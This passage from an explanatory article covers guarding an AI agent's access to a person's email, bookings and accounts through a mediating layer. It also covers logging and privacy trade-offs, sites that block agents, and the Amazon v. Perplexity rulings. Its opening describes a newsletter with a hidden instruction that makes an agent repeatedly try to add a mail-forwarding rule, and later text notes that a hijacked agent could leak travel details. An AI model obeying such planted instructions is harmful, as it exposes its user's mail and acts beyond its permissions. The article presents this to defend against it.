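Repeated refusals are weak evidence that the agent needs more access, because the agent may be attempting actions its job doesn't require. Suppose a daily newsletter contains a hidden instruction to add a forwarding rule, and Ruth's agent tries to follow it every morning for 40 days. The log will show 40 refusals, all caused by that newsletter. Some of those runs may also fail because the instruction distracted the agent, so a correlation between refusals and failed runs doesn't prove that the agent needed the permission. The reviewer should check whether a person doing the same job by hand would need that permission.

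Also, an unused permission may still be needed. For example, Ruth's agent might need to cancel a booking change only when the airline charges her twice. Silverlock raises both problems but gives no results from using the loop.

### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

Reviews and investigations both rely on the layer's own log. Adapted to Ruth's errand, an entry with some of the fields that Silverlock proposes might look like this:

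```
task:        move Wednesday flight
on behalf of: Ruth
checked by:  mail rules, version 12
operation:   create (send one email)
recipient:   sister
decision:    allowed
outcome:     sent
```

The log should record each operation, because an agent that has read 10,000 records poses a different problem from one that has changed them. It should also distinguish what the agent requested from what it received, and list any traffic the layer couldn't inspect, since reviewers might otherwise mistake a gap in the log for inactivity.

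Silverlock argues that a useful log doesn't need complete prompts, responses or network traffic. But even a short log would show when Ruth is away and whom she writes to, and a single search for a clinic could reveal an illness. Her sister and everyone else who writes to her would also appear in the log without having agreed to it.

Leaving raw data out of a record helps only if the rest of the record doesn't repeat it. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, Azure SRE Agent discards raw query results but keeps its tool call history, including summarised results, in the conversation. A summary could contain a secret, as the agent's report on the code repository did.

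Ruth's layer can leave the text of emails out of its log, because her sent folder already has it and the agent isn't allowed to delete anything. It should keep log entries long enough for her to spot a strange charge on her card statement, then erase them. An employer also has to decide who may read the log, since it can easily become a record of how each employee works.

### Services that turn agents away

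A website may block the agent even if the bastion layer works perfectly. Websites try to detect automated visitors by their network address, browser features and the way they click. A remote browser in a data centre stands out because few customers connect from data centres. The website may then show a puzzle, require a code or lock the account.

Disposable browsers trigger such checks more often because each one looks like a new device. The layer could save the cookie that identifies a familiar browser, but it would then have one more secret to protect. Running the sandbox on a spare computer at home gives it a familiar IP address, but Ruth then has to block it from reaching the other devices on her network.

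Some apps also reject the certificate that the layer's proxy uses to decrypt traffic, because they accept only certificates their developer has chosen in advance. Ruth could use the service's website instead. Handling the task herself would be better than exempting the app from decryption, which would leave the layer little to check.

An agent could also identify itself through Web Bot Auth, a draft standard in which the agent signs its requests and the website verifies the signature. Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare's Agent Readiness Score* describes adoption outside Cloudflare's own sites as almost zero. Identification makes an agent easier to block, which was an issue in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

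Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, whose agent shops in users' Amazon accounts. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the agent's requests resembled ordinary browsing, that the agent broke Amazon's terms of service, and that it sent private account data to Perplexity's servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which agents don't look at.

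In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its AI shopping agent from accessing Amazon, finding that the company probably needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the users'. The order never took effect, and on August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the court reasoned that, under the federal computer-hacking law, the users had "accessed" Amazon through the agent and Perplexity had not. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

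The decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, so it doesn't give Ruth a right to use an agent wherever she likes. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that other legal issues remain. A shop whose terms forbid agents may still block one or close the customer's account.

The technically safer design could be in a weaker legal position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) discusses *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the same court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have given that company their passwords. Comet runs on the user's own computer and gets its instructions from Perplexity's servers. A company that stores Ruth's password and logs in from its own data centre looks more like Power Ventures, and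 it is unclear how the August ruling would apply to it.

### Minimal arrangements for an employer and a private person

An employer has staff to look after a bastion layer, can issue narrow credentials for its own accounts, and can install the proxy's certificate on company computers. Microsoft advises that platform and security teams govern the access of its Azure SRE Agent, while infrastructure teams use the agent. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. At the lower one, the agent can only read and must ask for temporary rights to change anything.

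Ruth has no such team. The credential proxies are free, but she would also have to maintain a firewall, certificates and a description of her airline's website, which is too much work for booking an occasional flight. She can get much of the protection by giving the agent less to do.

| | Employer | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One routine job through an API, such as comparing ledgers every night | One errand that ends in a suggestion or a draft |
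| Access to data | A short-lived token for that job | A few forwarded messages and a calendar that shows only busy times |
| Network | All traffic through the company's proxy, with unlisted destinations blocked | Whatever the agent's supplier provides |
| Actions | One fixed output without review, approval for other changes, no deletions | None in the user's accounts |
| Records | A log outside the sandbox, with a named person to review the rules | The supplier's chat history |

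The employer's version follows Silverlock's recommended first steps: start with one agent, replace its standing key with a short-lived credential, and send its tool calls and outgoing connections through checks. The company gives up tracking individual items, so private data can still leave through an approved output that accepts free text. Staff may also approve a harmful change, and someone still has to update the rules when an API changes.

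In the private version, Ruth deletes the booking reference from the airline's confirmation and forwards it to the agent's own mailbox. The agent suggests a Thursday flight and drafts the email to her sister. Ruth then changes the booking and sends the email herself. A hijacked agent can't search her archive, request a password reset or spend her money, because it has no access to the accounts involved.

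She gives up control over where the forwarded details go, so a hijacked agent could still tell a stranger when she will be away. She has no independent log and has to trust the supplier. She still has to check the draft for false information before sending it. The arrangement also saves her less work, and for a single flight, doing the whole errand herself may be quicker.
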